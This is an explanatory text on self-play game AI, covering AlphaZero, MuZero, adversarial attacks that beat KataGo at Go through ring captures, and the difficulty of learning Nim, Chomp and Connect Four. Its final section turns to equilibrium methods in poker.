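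*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017), the first account of the match, reports that AlphaZero won 28 chess games against Stockfish, drew 72 and lost none. The result was disputed because several match conditions may have handicapped Stockfish. Both programs had one minute for each move, so Stockfish couldn't save time for difficult positions. It also had only one gigabyte of memory for storing positions it had already analysed. At 70 million positions a second, it would search 4.2 billion positions in a minute, leaving about a quarter of a byte for each.

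DeepMind ran a larger match for the version published in *Science* a year later, after what VentureBeat described as months of revisions during peer review. Each program had three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move, and Stockfish ran on the same number of processor cores as in the computer chess championship. AlphaZero won 155 of the 1,000 games, lost 6 and drew the rest. In further matches, it also beat a newer Stockfish and one with a strong library of opening moves, both by large margins.

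| Match | AlphaZero's wins, draws and losses | AlphaZero's score | Equivalent Elo lead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2017, one minute per move | 28, 72, 0 | 64% | about 100 |
| 2018, three hours plus 15 seconds per move | 155, 839, 6 | 57% | about 50 |

The lead under the fairer conditions was about half as large, but over 1,000 games it was far too consistent to be luck. The comparison is still open to objection because the two programs can't run on equal hardware. AlphaZero used four TPUs as well as ordinary processors, and Stockfish can't use TPUs. DeepMind also ran every match itself. The best outside evidence for AlphaZero's strength is that Stockfish later relied on Leela Chess Zero, an open-source imitation of AlphaZero.

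AlphaZero searched 60,000 positions a second, about a thousandth as many as Stockfish, so it was much closer to the selective player that Shannon had preferred. Silver and colleagues wrote that its success called into question the belief that alpha-beta search was inherently superior at chess. Stockfish later kept alpha-beta search and improved a great deal by evaluating positions with a neural network, which suggests that AlphaZero's learned evaluation mattered more than its type of search.

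AlphaZero is a general method for building narrow systems, which Brundage distinguished in 2016 from methods for building general ones. DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, so the one that plays chess can't play Go. Hassabis writes that AlphaZero taught itself to master "any 2-player perfect information game", meaning one in which both players can see everything, but DeepMind's published results cover three such games.

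### MuZero: learning a model of the game

AlphaZero's search still needed the rules to work out what position each move would lead to. MuZero, introduced by Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, removed this requirement as well by learning three functions. The first turns what the program observes, such as a board or a video-game screen, into a list of numbers called a hidden state. The second takes a hidden state and a possible action, and predicts the next hidden state and any immediate reward. The third takes a hidden state and returns move probabilities and a value, as AlphaZero's network does.

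Tree search then runs entirely on hidden states. During training, MuZero predicts five steps ahead, and the algorithm compares its predicted rewards, values and move probabilities with what the real game and later searches produced. A hidden state only has to support accurate predictions of those three quantities, so it need not represent the actual board.

MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it at Go. It set a new record on 57 Atari games, where its median score was about 20 times that of human testers. Lookahead helped much less in Atari than in Go, and the benefit levelled off at around 100 simulations per move. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that the learned model was less accurate in Atari.

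MuZero's search doesn't use the game's rules, but its training still takes place in a real game that responds correctly to every action and reports the score. The main Atari result used 20 billion frames of play, more than ten years' worth at the consoles' normal speed. A second version, which reused old experience, reached a median score seven times the human level with only 200 million frames per game, or about 39 days of play. Either amount is easy to arrange in software, but a robot or a hospital could not so easily provide ten years of fast, harmless trial and error.

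### Which features of Go the method needs

The computer scientist Pedro Domingos doubted that AlphaZero's ideas would readily generalise because, as he told Quanta Magazine (2018), "Games are a very, very unusual thing." DeepMind's sequence of programs helps make that doubt more precise, because each new program worked without something the earlier ones had used.

| Feature of Go | Does the method depend on it? |
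| --- | --- |
| A large archive of expert games | No. AlphaGo Zero used none |
| A symmetrical board with the same rules everywhere | No. Chess and shogi have neither |
| A win or a loss in every game | No. Chess allows draws |
| Exact rules for looking ahead | Not always. MuZero learned a substitute |
| Both players see everything | Yes, in these versions. MuZero does not directly address games such as poker |
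| Each move has one definite result | Yes, in these versions. MuZero's model leaves out chance |
| Millions of cheap attempts, each with an automatic score | Yes. Every version relied on them |

The last row is close to Karpathy's test, that an environment should be resettable, efficient and rewardable. It is also the hardest to reproduce elsewhere. A laboratory running one day-long experiment at a time would need more than 13,000 years to make as many attempts as AlphaGo Zero made in three days.

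Even in Go, automatic scoring took some work. Under the usual human rules, players stop when they agree which stones are dead, and the score isn't well defined if they stop before settling the boundaries. During training, DeepMind used the Tromp-Taylor rules, which let a computer score any final position. This change was easy because both methods give the same result for properly finished games. Formal mathematics has a similarly exact check, and Hassabis describes AlphaProof, DeepMind's theorem-proving system, as the most direct descendant of AlphaGo's architecture.

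## The attack that beats superhuman Go programs

Matches against champions measure a program's average-case performance, meaning how well it does against the opponents it normally meets. Its worst-case performance is how well it does against the opponent best suited to beating it. Lee Sedol had only five games to find a weakness in AlphaGo. In 2022 researchers gave a learning program about a million games to find one in KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. It learned to beat KataGo almost every time, although it otherwise played so badly that novices could beat it.

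The programmer David Wu and many volunteers built KataGo. It learns by self-play, much as AlphaZero does, and professionals use it to analyse games.

### Measuring the worst case

Exploitability is how much a player can lose to the opponent best suited to beat it. For a player π, it is

v* − min_σ v(π, σ)

where *v*(π, σ) is π's average result against an opponent σ, and *v*\* is the average result that perfect play guarantees. Suppose a win at Go counts as 1 and a loss as 0, and the player takes each colour half the time. Perfect play wins with one colour and loses with the other, so *v*\* is 0.5. A perfect player has an exploitability of 0, and a player that some opponent can beat every time has the maximum of 0.5.

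Finding the best opponent exactly is infeasible in Go because it would mean searching every possible game. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, instead froze a player and trained an opponent against it by reinforcement learning. The opponent's win rate sets a lower limit on the player's exploitability. They also warn that exploitability alone can mislead, because a strong chess program that loses to one very clever line of play scores no better than a program that always resigns. The amount of training the opponent needed therefore matters too.

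Timbers and colleagues tried this on a copy of AlphaZero that they had trained. In Go, the opponent won through a quirk of scoring. It kept playing until the board was almost full, both sides passed, and the computer counted stones that people would have removed as dead. In chess, the opponent beat an early version of the program but not later ones. The researchers think it never won a game against the later versions that it could learn from, so its failure is weak evidence that those versions had no serious weakness.

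### Training an adversary

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked KataGo, a program whose strength was less open to doubt. Their attacking program, the adversary, could only place stones or pass, like any other player. During training, it could give a frozen copy of KataGo's network any position and see the output, but it couldn't read the weights.

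The training resembled AlphaZero's, with two main changes. First, the adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo instead of itself, and learned only from its own moves, because learning from KataGo's moves would have taught it to imitate KataGo. Second, when it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

An adversary that starts by playing random moves would lose every game against a superhuman opponent. Wang and colleagues therefore first trained it against weak networks from early in KataGo's training, and switched to a stronger one whenever the adversary won more than half its games. Once the adversary could beat the strongest network, they gradually increased KataGo's search, up to 131,072 visits (simulations in the tree search) per move.

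The first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass, which ended the game while KataGo was behind under the computer scoring rules. It used 0.13% of KataGo's training compute and won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. But most human players would have called those games wins for KataGo, and letting KataGo search with only eight visits per move cut the adversary's win rate to 15%.

To rule out this trick, the team patched KataGo so that it couldn't pass while it had a legal move outside completely safe territory. The first adversary then lost all 1,000 of its games. The team trained a second adversary the same way against the patched version, and this one learned a different and much more effective strategy. Its training took about 2,200 GPU days, or 14% of a deliberately low estimate of the GPU days used to train KataGo. The table shows the results.

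| KataGo's visits per move | KataGo version | Games | Adversary's win rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No search | Patched | 1,048 | 100% |
| No search | Unpatched | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | Patched | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 4,096 | Unpatched | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | Unpatched | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | Unpatched | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is superhuman beyond about 128 visits, so it was far stronger than any human in the last four rows. If KataGo played each colour equally often, the attack's 97.3% win rate at 4,096 visits means KataGo's exploitability was at least 0.473, close to the maximum of 0.5. The figures for one million and 10 million visits are less precise, since 36 wins in 50 games is compatible with a true win rate from about 58% to 84%.

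More search helps KataGo. With 500,000 visits instead of 1,600, it found a winning move in eight of ten positions where it had previously made a losing one. But 10 million visits take over an hour per move on good consumer hardware, while the adversary used only 600 visits. The adversary also learned to set traps that KataGo had to detect more moves in advance. In five positions from games that KataGo lost at one million visits, it still chose a losing move after a billion.

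### The ring

Go players call the empty points next to a group of stones its liberties. The adversary first places a small group in an area that KataGo controls. KataGo surrounds this group with stones that join into a ring, which Wang and colleagues call a cyclic group. The adversary then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it by filling its liberties.

For most of this time KataGo could save the ring, for instance by capturing some of the stones around it, but it plays elsewhere. In one game the adversary began its trap on move 20, and until move 189 KataGo could have escaped with moves that someone who had played for a few months might have found. KataGo's network typically estimates its chance of winning at more than 99% until shortly before the capture. Most of the adversary's wins in the sample games on *Cyclic attack*, a page of the team's game records, are by more than 100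 points.

Wu gave a likely explanation in a comment on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, a 2023 blog post about the attack. KataGo uses a convolutional network, in which each layer mostly passes information between neighbouring points on the board. Such a network could count a group's liberties by passing running totals from stone to stone. If a stone had one liberty of its own and received a total of three from its eastern neighbour, it would pass four to the west. This works for a line of stones or a group that branches like a tree, but in a ring the totals can travel all the way round and count the same liberties again. A group with five liberties might then look as safe as one with 10 or 15.

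Wu said he was more than 70% confident that this was roughly right. In his tests, the error often disappeared when he edited a position to break the ring, even if the stones inside remained surrounded. Wang and colleagues also found that changing the colour of a single stone could break a ring and drastically change KataGo's evaluation, although it barely affected the real state of the game. These tests are good evidence that the ring causes the error, but they don't confirm that the network counts liberties in the way Wu describes.

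### Why self-play did not remove the flaw

The mathematical reason to expect self-play to remove weaknesses applies to idealised versions of it, not to KataGo's training. Those versions provably converge to a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing only their own. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, an equilibrium strategy has an exploitability of zero. KataGo's training uses an approximate network and a limited number of games, so the proof doesn't guarantee anything about the strategy the program has reached when training stops.

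Self-play also trains the network mainly on positions that the program itself reaches. Wu estimated that large rings that aren't safe for another reason occur in fewer than one in 1,000 games. A rule that miscounts their liberties therefore does very little harm in training, while a correct rule would be harder to learn and take up more of the network.

Using the same network on both sides makes this worse. If a network wrongly rates a ring as safe, the copy playing against it makes the same mistake and is unlikely to attack. The ring usually survives, so the result appears to confirm the error. Ordinary self-play doesn't include a different opponent that could expose the mistake.

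### Novices, experts and other programs

A novice on Wang and colleagues' team beat the ring-building adversary as both black and white. The team also let the public play the adversary on an online Go server for a month. After more than 2,300 games, its ranking was about 17 kyu, a novice level.

The adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, professionals beat novices, and novices beat the adversary. Elo ratings can't represent this loop. KataGo's high rating is still a good guide to its results against people who play normally, but not against the adversary.

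People can use the strategy too. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned it from the adversary's games and applied it without a computer's help. He won 14 of 15 games against the strongest KataGo bot then available on the server. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start. A human professional with that handicap would almost never lose to anyone. He also beat KataGo and another program, Leela Zero, when each used 100,000 visits per move.

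Without further training, the adversary won 6.1% of 132 games against Leela Zero and 3.5% of 142 against Facebook's ELF OpenGo. These rates are low, but a novice-level player should win essentially no games against either program. The adversary was also at a disadvantage because its search still predicted KataGo's moves rather than its opponent's. People have since used rings to beat several other leading programs, including ELF OpenGo and Tencent's FineArt, so the flaw is not unique to KataGo.

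### Three attempts at a defence

In December 2022, Wu responded by starting 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games from hand-picked positions containing rings, and the share later rose to a few tenths of a percent. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against a new network using 32 visits per move. But after Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further against such networks, it won 47% of games against the new network at 4,096 visits per move, still by capturing rings.

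Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence on later networks. A new adversary won 65% of games against the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits and 27% at 65,536. Another adversary found a weakness unrelated to rings. It got KataGo to give away two stones needlessly in a position where a rule against repeating earlier positions stopped KataGo from recapturing, which brought a dead group back to life. This "gift attack" won 91% of games at 512 visits but worked less well against deeper search. According to *Positional adversarial training*, the team's page on these attacks, Pelrine could copy it only when KataGo played without search.

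Wu added positions from both attacks to KataGo's training. Tseng and colleagues then trained an adversary that builds larger rings, and it won 56% of games against the May 2024 network at 65,536 visits. They report no results for newer KataGo networks, which may be harder to beat.

For the second defence, the team alternated between training KataGo against the latest adversary and training the adversary against the improved KataGo. After nine rounds, KataGo beat all the adversaries it had trained against, but the last adversary, which it had not yet trained against, won 42% of games at 65,536 visits. A separately trained adversary won 81% at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. The defence also seems to have weakened KataGo's ordinary play, since the original network won 66% of games against the defended one when both used 4,096 visits.

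The third defence replaced the convolutional network with a vision transformer, in which distant parts of the board can exchange information directly. If convolution alone caused the flaw, this should have removed it. The team trained such a program from scratch and estimates that it reached the level of the best humans at 32,768 visits. *Vision transformer*, their page about the program, reports that it won two of three games against professionals. Yet even at 65,536 visits, it lost 78% of games to the original adversary after further training.

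| Defended program, at 65,536 visits | Best new adversary's win rate | Adversary's training compute, relative to the program's |
| --- | --- | --- |
| KataGo of May 2024, trained on ring positions | 56% | 9% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% | 26% |
| Vision transformer | 78% | 467% |

The last figure is so high because the transformer had relatively little training and the total includes the original adversary's training. The extra training alone took about three-quarters as much compute as training the transformer. Tseng and colleagues conclude that convolution does not cause the flaw and that self-play is a likely remaining candidate. Wu's point about scarce examples fits this result, since rings were presumably rare in the transformer's self-play too.

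The defences increased the compute needed for attacks, and defending against any one fixed attack took little compute. But in the second experiment, finding new attacks took 18 times as much compute as learning to defend against them, which limited how many the program could train on. Tseng and colleagues suggest looking for ways to generate varied attacks with less compute, or training against a more varied set of opponents.

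### Superhuman but not solved

The title *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* goes too far, because KataGo is still superhuman against ordinary opponents, who don't build rings on purpose. One commenter on the post also argued that the contest was unusual, since a computer with unlimited access to a simulation of Magnus Carlsen, the former world chess champion, could presumably find weaknesses in his play too.

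The blog post's author replied that preparing for a particular opponent is a normal part of chess and Go, and that exploiting Carlsen's weaknesses would probably take another very strong player. This reply is persuasive. KataGo's losses are remarkable because they were so easy to avoid. Tseng and colleagues call a system "human-robust" if a person of ordinary skill could never do consistently much better by taking over some of its decisions. None of the Go programs they tested met this standard, because an amateur could have stepped in and saved the ring.

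These results show that AI has not solved Go in the worst case. The computer scored the lost rings correctly, so the results don't show a fault in the automatic check. KataGo had practised too little with such positions. The adversary learned from the same kind of automatic score, so its success is another example of reinforcement learning solving a verifiable problem, in this case how to beat one particular program.

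It is harder to verify that nobody can exploit a Go program, because a single successful attack would disprove it, however many had failed before. Wei's law covers only tasks that are easy to verify, so it doesn't apply to building such a program. Enthusiasts and professionals had been using KataGo since 2019, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited its trouble with rings before their adversary did.

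## Nim: a simple game that self-play fails to learn

Unlike Go, Nim has a known perfect strategy, which fits in a three-line program. Two players take turns removing one or more counters from one of several heaps, and whoever takes the last counter wins.

### How to play perfectly

The mathematician Charles Bouton published a complete solution in 1901. Write the size of each heap in binary and add the columns without carrying, so that a column's total is 1 if it contains an odd number of 1s and 0 if it contains an even number. The result is called the nim-sum, and programmers call the operation XOR. For heaps of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, it works out as follows:

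| Heap | Eights | Fours | Twos | Ones |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 7 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Nim-sum | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The nim-sum here is 9. The player to move will lose against perfect play if the nim-sum is zero, and can win otherwise. Every move changes exactly one heap, so a move from a nim-sum of zero always makes at least one column odd. If the nim-sum isn't zero, the player can pick a heap with a 1 in the leftmost odd column and replace its size *h* with *h* XOR the nim-sum. That number is always smaller than *h*, so the move is legal, and it makes the nim-sum zero. The empty board also has a nim-sum of zero, so a player who keeps restoring zero will take the last counter.

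In the example, only the heap of nine has a 1 in the eights column. Since 9 XOR 9 is 0, the only winning first move is to remove that whole heap. In Python, the following lines list every winning move in any position:

```
s = 0
for h in heaps: s ^= h
wins = [(i, h ^ s) for i, h in enumerate(heaps) if h ^ s < h]
```

### Why partial clues don't help

Suppose a player can't see the heap that started with nine counters. The other four heaps hold at most seven each, so their nim-sum is between 0 and 7, and exactly one of the hidden heap's ten possible sizes would make the nim-sum of all five heaps zero. If all ten sizes are equally likely, the position has a 10% chance of being lost, whatever the visible heaps contain.

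The best move is just as hard to guess. With heaps of three and five visible and a third hidden, the winning move is to take the whole heap of three if the hidden heap has five counters, or the whole heap of five if it has three. In chess, by contrast, a player who sees most of the board and is a queen ahead is probably winning.

This matters for self-play because AlphaZero's training loop depends on building on partial progress. In chess, even a crude pattern, such as that extra pieces are good, makes a network's evaluations better than chance. In Nim, a pattern that covers all but one of the heaps may not improve the evaluations at all, so there is no obvious way for learning to start.

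Each digit of the nim-sum is a parity, meaning it depends only on whether a count is odd or even. Researchers have long known that neural networks can have trouble learning parity from examples. Self-play makes this harder by adding wrong labels, because when both players are weak, the player who should have lost often wins.

Nim also represents a larger family called impartial games. In these games, both players have the same moves available, unlike in chess, where each player moves only their own pieces. By the Sprague-Grundy theorem, every position in a finite impartial game where the last player to move wins is equivalent to a single Nim heap.

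### Five, six and seven heaps

In *Impartial Games*, Zhou and Riis (2022) trained an AlphaZero-style program on Nim and compared its choices with the nim-sum. Their revised version, published in 2026, covers starting positions with five, six and seven heaps, where each extra heap holds the next odd number of objects. They measured how often the value network correctly told won positions from lost ones. The last column of the table gives a baseline calculated from the nim-sum, which is the accuracy of calling every position won if all positions count equally.

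| Heaps | Possible positions | Simulations per move | Value network's accuracy | Always answering "won" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 3,840 | 50 | about 90% | 90% |
| 6 | 46,080 | 60 | just over 60% | 92.5% |
| 7 | 645,120 | 100 | about 50% | 93.6% |

Zhou and Riis compare the network's accuracy with 50%, the score expected from random guessing. A program that always predicts a win for the player to move would score much higher, because most Nim positions are won for that player. They tested every position on five heaps, so a network could reach the 90% figure there without learning anything about nim-sums. On the larger boards they tested 10,000 random positions, and unless they balanced the sample between wins and losses, the network did far worse than that program would have.

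With five heaps, the policy network was clearly better than random at choosing moves, though the move it rated highest was right only about 40% of the time. With seven heaps, it was almost indistinguishable from random choice. The program's rating against its own earlier versions rose quickly on five heaps, but on seven it levelled off after about 420 rounds of training.

In the five-heap starting position, the network gave a prior of 97.9% to the correct move, taking the whole heap of nine. But with heaps of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9, it gave 97.4% to taking eight counters from the nine, when the only winning move is to take seven. More search didn't fix this. After about four million simulations, the program had tried the winning move roughly nine times.

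In one six-heap position, search did overcome a bad prior: after 65,536 simulations, just over half of the visits had gone to the only winning move. On the seven-heap starting board, the priors were nearly uniform and the value estimates were close to zero. That position has three winning moves: taking three from the heap of nine, seven from the heap of eleven, or eleven from the heap of thirteen. (The paper's list mistakenly has seven from the heap of nine.) After four million simulations, the winning moves in the heaps of eleven and thirteen had each received about 1% of the visits, less than they would have received from an even split among the 49 legal moves.

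### Is parity to blame?

Zhou and Riis ran two further experiments to find the cause. In the first, they replaced the networks with lookup tables that stored a separate entry for each position, and left the rest of the training on five heaps unchanged. The table chose moves with about 80% accuracy, twice that of the network. Self-play and search therefore produced usable training data on this board, but the network failed to learn from it. The experiment can't show what happens on much larger boards, where training would never reach most positions.

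In the second version, one player could take counters only from the first, third and fifth heaps, and the other only from the second and fourth. Parity no longer matters, because each player does best by taking one counter at a time to make their supply last. The program learned this within ten rounds. That fits the parity explanation, but many other explanations would predict the same result, because "always take one" is such an easy rule.

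### Champions and experts

Zhou and Riis distinguish two levels of mastery. A champion gets the best possible result against any opponent from the standard starting position. An expert plays the best move in every position that can arise. These levels correspond closely to weakly and strongly solving a game. KataGo wasn't even a champion in this sense, since the ring attack beat it from the standard starting position.

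Their example is a heap of two beside 100 heaps of one. The winning first move is to take both counters from the heap of two. Every remaining heap then has one counter, so neither player has any real choice, and a program can become a champion by memorising a single move. An expert also has to know how to play when the heap of two is still there with, say, 37 single counters. The winning move is to take one counter from the heap of two if the number of singles is odd and both if it is even. Self-play does little to teach a champion this rule, because such positions never arise when it plays well.

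Zhou and Riis also looked for blind spots in Leela Chess Zero, the open-source imitation of AlphaZero. In a position from a game against Stockfish, White could force checkmate in five moves, but Leela had not found the mate after searching more than a million positions. They say an ordinary alpha-beta program would typically find it almost at once. The first move of the mate had the second-highest prior, 16.5%, so a low prior for that move can't explain why Leela missed it. The search presumably neglected a necessary later move.

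Nothing in that position obviously depends on parity. Zhou and Riis also tested a pawn endgame built to imitate a variant of Nim. Leela's policy network gave a losing move the highest probability, but a search of three positions was enough to correct it. Both examples show that Leela falls short of expert play, but they are weak evidence that parity is a serious problem in chess.

### Can AlphaZero master any such game?

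On 10 March 2026, Hassabis claimed that AlphaZero can master any two-player game of perfect information. Three days later, Queen Mary University of London announced in *Søren Riis and Bei Zhou show AI's game-playing still has flaws* (2026) that the Nim paper had appeared in the journal *Machine Learning*. Nim is a two-player game of perfect information, and anyone who can calculate a nim-sum can play it perfectly, so beating people who don't know the formula wouldn't amount to mastering it.

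But Zhou and Riis tested their own program, which was far smaller than DeepMind's. Its network had a single shared layer with 128 units. AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations per move during training, while this program ran between 50 and 100. With 49 possible first moves on seven heaps, 100 simulations allow about two for each, which gives the policy network little to learn from. The runs with four million simulations took place after training, so they don't show whether more simulations during training would have helped.

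The input may also have made the task harder. The program received a 1 for each remaining counter, a 0 for each one removed and a −1 between heaps. To find the nim-sum, the network had to count each heap, convert the count to binary and compare the columns. It also had to learn from examples that the order of the heaps doesn't matter. Zhou and Riis acknowledge the mismatch and say they weren't trying to prove that AlphaZero can't master Nim. They tried adding layers, which often made training unstable, but left other designs for later work.

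DeepMind could probably master seven-heap Nim with enough computing power, because the game has only 645,120 positions. But a claim about "any" game also covers Nim with 50 heaps, and DeepMind has published nothing to suggest that AlphaZero would learn that. The Nim experiments are a good reason to doubt the universal claim, though they don't refute it.

### Showing the network the previous board

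In *Overcoming a Learning Bottleneck in Impartial Games*, Riis (2024) investigated what a network needs to play Nim well. He proved that networks can't choose the right move on boards of every size if their number of layers is fixed and their weights and thresholds stay within fixed limits as the board grows. His proof uses a heap of two counters beside many heaps that each hold one counter or none. Choosing the winning move there requires knowing whether the number of one-counter heaps is odd or even. By an established theorem, circuits with these limits can't compute this parity for arbitrarily many inputs.

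The theorem doesn't explain the earlier failure. Zhou and Riis used an LSTM, a network that reads its input one symbol at a time and carries a memory forward. It takes more steps on a larger board, so it falls outside the theorem's restriction. In principle, such a network could keep a running nim-sum as it reads each heap, but training didn't find that solution.

Riis's simplest repair is to show the network two boards, the current one and the one before the opponent's move. Earlier positions don't affect the best move in Nim, but they can make it much easier to find. Suppose a player takes the heap of nine from the usual start, leaving 1, 3, 5 and 7 with a nim-sum of zero. The opponent then reduces the seven to four. Because the nim-sum was zero, the network can calculate the new one from the changed heap alone, as 7 XOR 4, or 3. The player now needs a heap that gets smaller when XORed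 with 3. Only the heap of three does, so the player takes all of it.

To test this, Riis trained networks on a million examples with 20 heaps of up to 15 counters. The network given two boards learned to restore a nim-sum of zero, while the one given only the current board had low accuracy. But the examples included the correct answers, so the experiment doesn't show that a network would learn the rule through self-play.

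The repair also works only once a player has reached a nim-sum of zero, so it doesn't help with the first move or after a mistake. Riis describes two ways to cover those cases, by playing out complete games under several different fixed policies or by reading the heaps in sequence as described above. Both take more steps on larger boards, and he didn't test whether self-play would find either.

### Connect Four and Chomp

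In *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, Kong, Ram and Yu (2026) later tested AlphaZero's method on two other games where a computer can calculate the best moves, Connect Four and Chomp. Chomp is an impartial game played on a rectangle of squares. Each player in turn picks a square and removes it along with everything below it and to its right. The player forced to take the top-left corner loses.

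The researchers compared plain AlphaZero training with two modified versions, one that showed the network the three most recent boards and one that added the solver's best moves to the training data. For each version, they played 60 full games using networks from three training runs, then tested the networks on a small sample of random positions.

| Game | Training | Games without a mistake | Moves matching the solver | Random positions correct |
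| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chomp, 9×10 | Plain | 0 of 60 | 61% | 17 of 34 |
| Chomp, 9×10 | Three boards | 0 of 60 | 48% | 6 of 34 |
| Chomp, 9×10 | Solver's moves | 34 of 60 | 95% | 34 of 34 |
| Chomp, 10×11 | Plain | 0 of 60 | 47% | 14 of 35 |
| Chomp, 10×11 | Three boards | 0 of 60 | 46% | 10 of 35 |
| Chomp, 10×11 | Solver's moves | 60 of 60 | 100% | 29 of 35 |
| Connect Four | Plain | 0 of 60 | 79% | 33 of 56 |
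| Connect Four | Solver's moves | 0 of 60 | 85% | 43 of 56 |

Access to earlier boards didn't help in Chomp, where one move can remove a large block of squares and there is no simple change to cancel. Riis's fix therefore seems to depend on a special feature of Nim.

Plain AlphaZero matched the solver on every winning turn in sample games on square 9×9 and 10×10 boards, but square Chomp has an easy winning strategy. The first player takes the square diagonally next to the poisoned one, which leaves two arms of equal length, and then copies each of the opponent's moves on the other arm. A program can win that way without knowing how to play most positions. The program trained with the solver's moves on the 10×11 board has a milder form of the same weakness. It made no mistakes in 60 full games but got six of 35 random positions wrong, so it may have learned to win full games without learning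 to play arbitrary positions reliably.

Kong and colleagues also measured how often self-play produces a wrong label. In Connect Four, the player in a theoretically lost position won 14% of the time. In Chomp, this happened only 3% to 4% of the time with plain AlphaZero, which still played badly, so wrong labels are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

The Connect Four results may exaggerate the program's mistakes. The solver gives a higher score to a faster win, so some of the moves that didn't match the solver's may still have been winning. The study also didn't vary the amount of search or the size of the network, and it warns against extending the results to other games.

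### One method or AI in general?

Nim is formalisable, simulable and very easy to verify, so it is a good counterexample to the idea that self-play will learn any game with those properties with modest resources. It isn't a counterexample to Wei's law, which is about AI as a whole. Even without Bouton's formula, a program could solve the seven-heap board by working backwards from the empty board, a method also used to build chess tablebases. If Deep Blue counts as AI, such a program arguably does too.

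There is some evidence that Nim is also hard to learn without self-play. *Intelligence at the Edge of Chaos* (2024) describes neural networks first trained on patterns generated by simple rules and then adapted to predict the best move in Nim. Most got no more than 20% of the moves right. But the researchers froze most of each network and retrained only its input and output layers, which would handicap it on any task that needs a new calculation.

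A harder test is whether an AI system can discover the formula. Riis traces this question to a 2017 challenge to find perfect play in Nim without being given the winning strategy. A language model that writes the three-line program today doesn't meet the challenge, because the solution has been in print for more than a century. A system that searches through code, as AlphaEvolve does, might have a better chance than AlphaZero, because XOR is a single operation in most programming languages and a computer can score each candidate program against exact results on small boards. The rule is easy to write in code but hard to learn as network weights, so success may depend more on how a system represents solutions than on how easily it can check them.

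## Poker, StarCraft, Dota, Stratego and Diplomacy

In chess, Go and Nim, both players see everything and take turns. Poker players hide their cards. In the video games StarCraft II and Dota 2, everyone acts at once and sees only part of the map. In the board game Diplomacy, seven players bargain in private and then move at the same time. All these games are still closed domains, because a computer can run their rules exactly and score the result. But AlphaZero's search assumes that each position has a definite value, which hidden information undermines.

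Betting with a strong poker hand shows why. The bet wins little if everyone folds, and opponents will learn to fold to a player who bets only with strong hands. So the value of the bet depends on how often the player would make the same bet with a weak hand.

### Nash equilibrium

In rock-paper-scissors, let a win score 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0. If a player picks Rock half the time, and Paper and Scissors a quarter of the time each, an opponent who always picks Paper wins half the games, ties a quarter and loses a quarter, averaging ½ − ¼ = +¼. If the player instead picks each move a third of the time, every reply averages ⅓ − ⅓ = 0. When both players do this, their strategies form a Nash equilibrium, because neither can gain by switching alone.

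Brown and Sandholm (2019), in *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*, explain that in a two-player zero-sum game, where one player wins what the other loses, a player using an equilibrium strategy can't lose on average to any opponent, as long as the rules favour neither side or the players swap sides. But an equilibrium player doesn't set out to exploit mistakes. In rock-paper-scissors, it only breaks even on average against someone who always picks Rock. In poker, it usually profits anyway, because many mistakes cost the opponent money even if the equilibrium player doesn't adapt to them.

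The guarantee no longer holds with three or more players. Brown and Sandholm's example is the Lemonade Stand Game, in which each player picks a point on a ring and wants to be as far as possible from the others. Any evenly spaced arrangement is an equilibrium, so three players can each correctly compute a different one. On a ring numbered like a clock face, Ann works out 12, 4 and 8 and goes to 12, Ben works out 1, 5 and 9 and goes to 1, and Cat works out 2, 6 and 10 and goes to 2. They end up bunched together even though none of them miscalculated.

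### Libratus and Pluribus

Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm built Libratus for two-player no-limit Texas hold'em and Pluribus for the six-player game. Both programs used counterfactual regret minimisation, a form of self-play. Each program simulated a hand, then went back over one player's decisions and calculated how much better or worse each alternative would have done. It added these differences to a running total for each action, called the action's regret, and chose actions with higher regret more often in later simulations.

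In rock-paper-scissors, a player who picks Rock against Paper scores −1. Scissors would have scored +1, so its regret is 2, and Paper would have tied, so its regret is 1. In the standard version of the method, the player next picks Scissors two-thirds of the time and Paper one-third. The strategies can keep cycling from round to round, but in a two-player zero-sum game their average converges to a Nash equilibrium.

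No-limit hold'em is too large to analyze in full, partly because a bet can be any whole number of dollars from $100 to $10,000. Pluribus considered at most 14 bet sizes at a time and grouped similar hands. Its basic strategy took eight days to compute on a 64-core server, which would have cost about $144 to rent.

Both programs also searched during play, but ordinary lookahead fails when information is hidden. Suppose a program playing rock-paper-scissors secretly picks its move first. If it looks one move ahead and assumes a perfect reply, it will value all three moves at zero. It may therefore pick Rock every time, and a real opponent would soon switch to Paper.

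Libratus avoided this problem by searching only when it could reach the end of the hand. With six players, that would take too much computation, so Pluribus stops earlier and assumes that each player may continue in any of four ways: by following the basic strategy, or a version of it that favours folding, calling or raising. Before it acts, it also works out what it would do with every hand it might hold, so that its bets don't reveal its cards.

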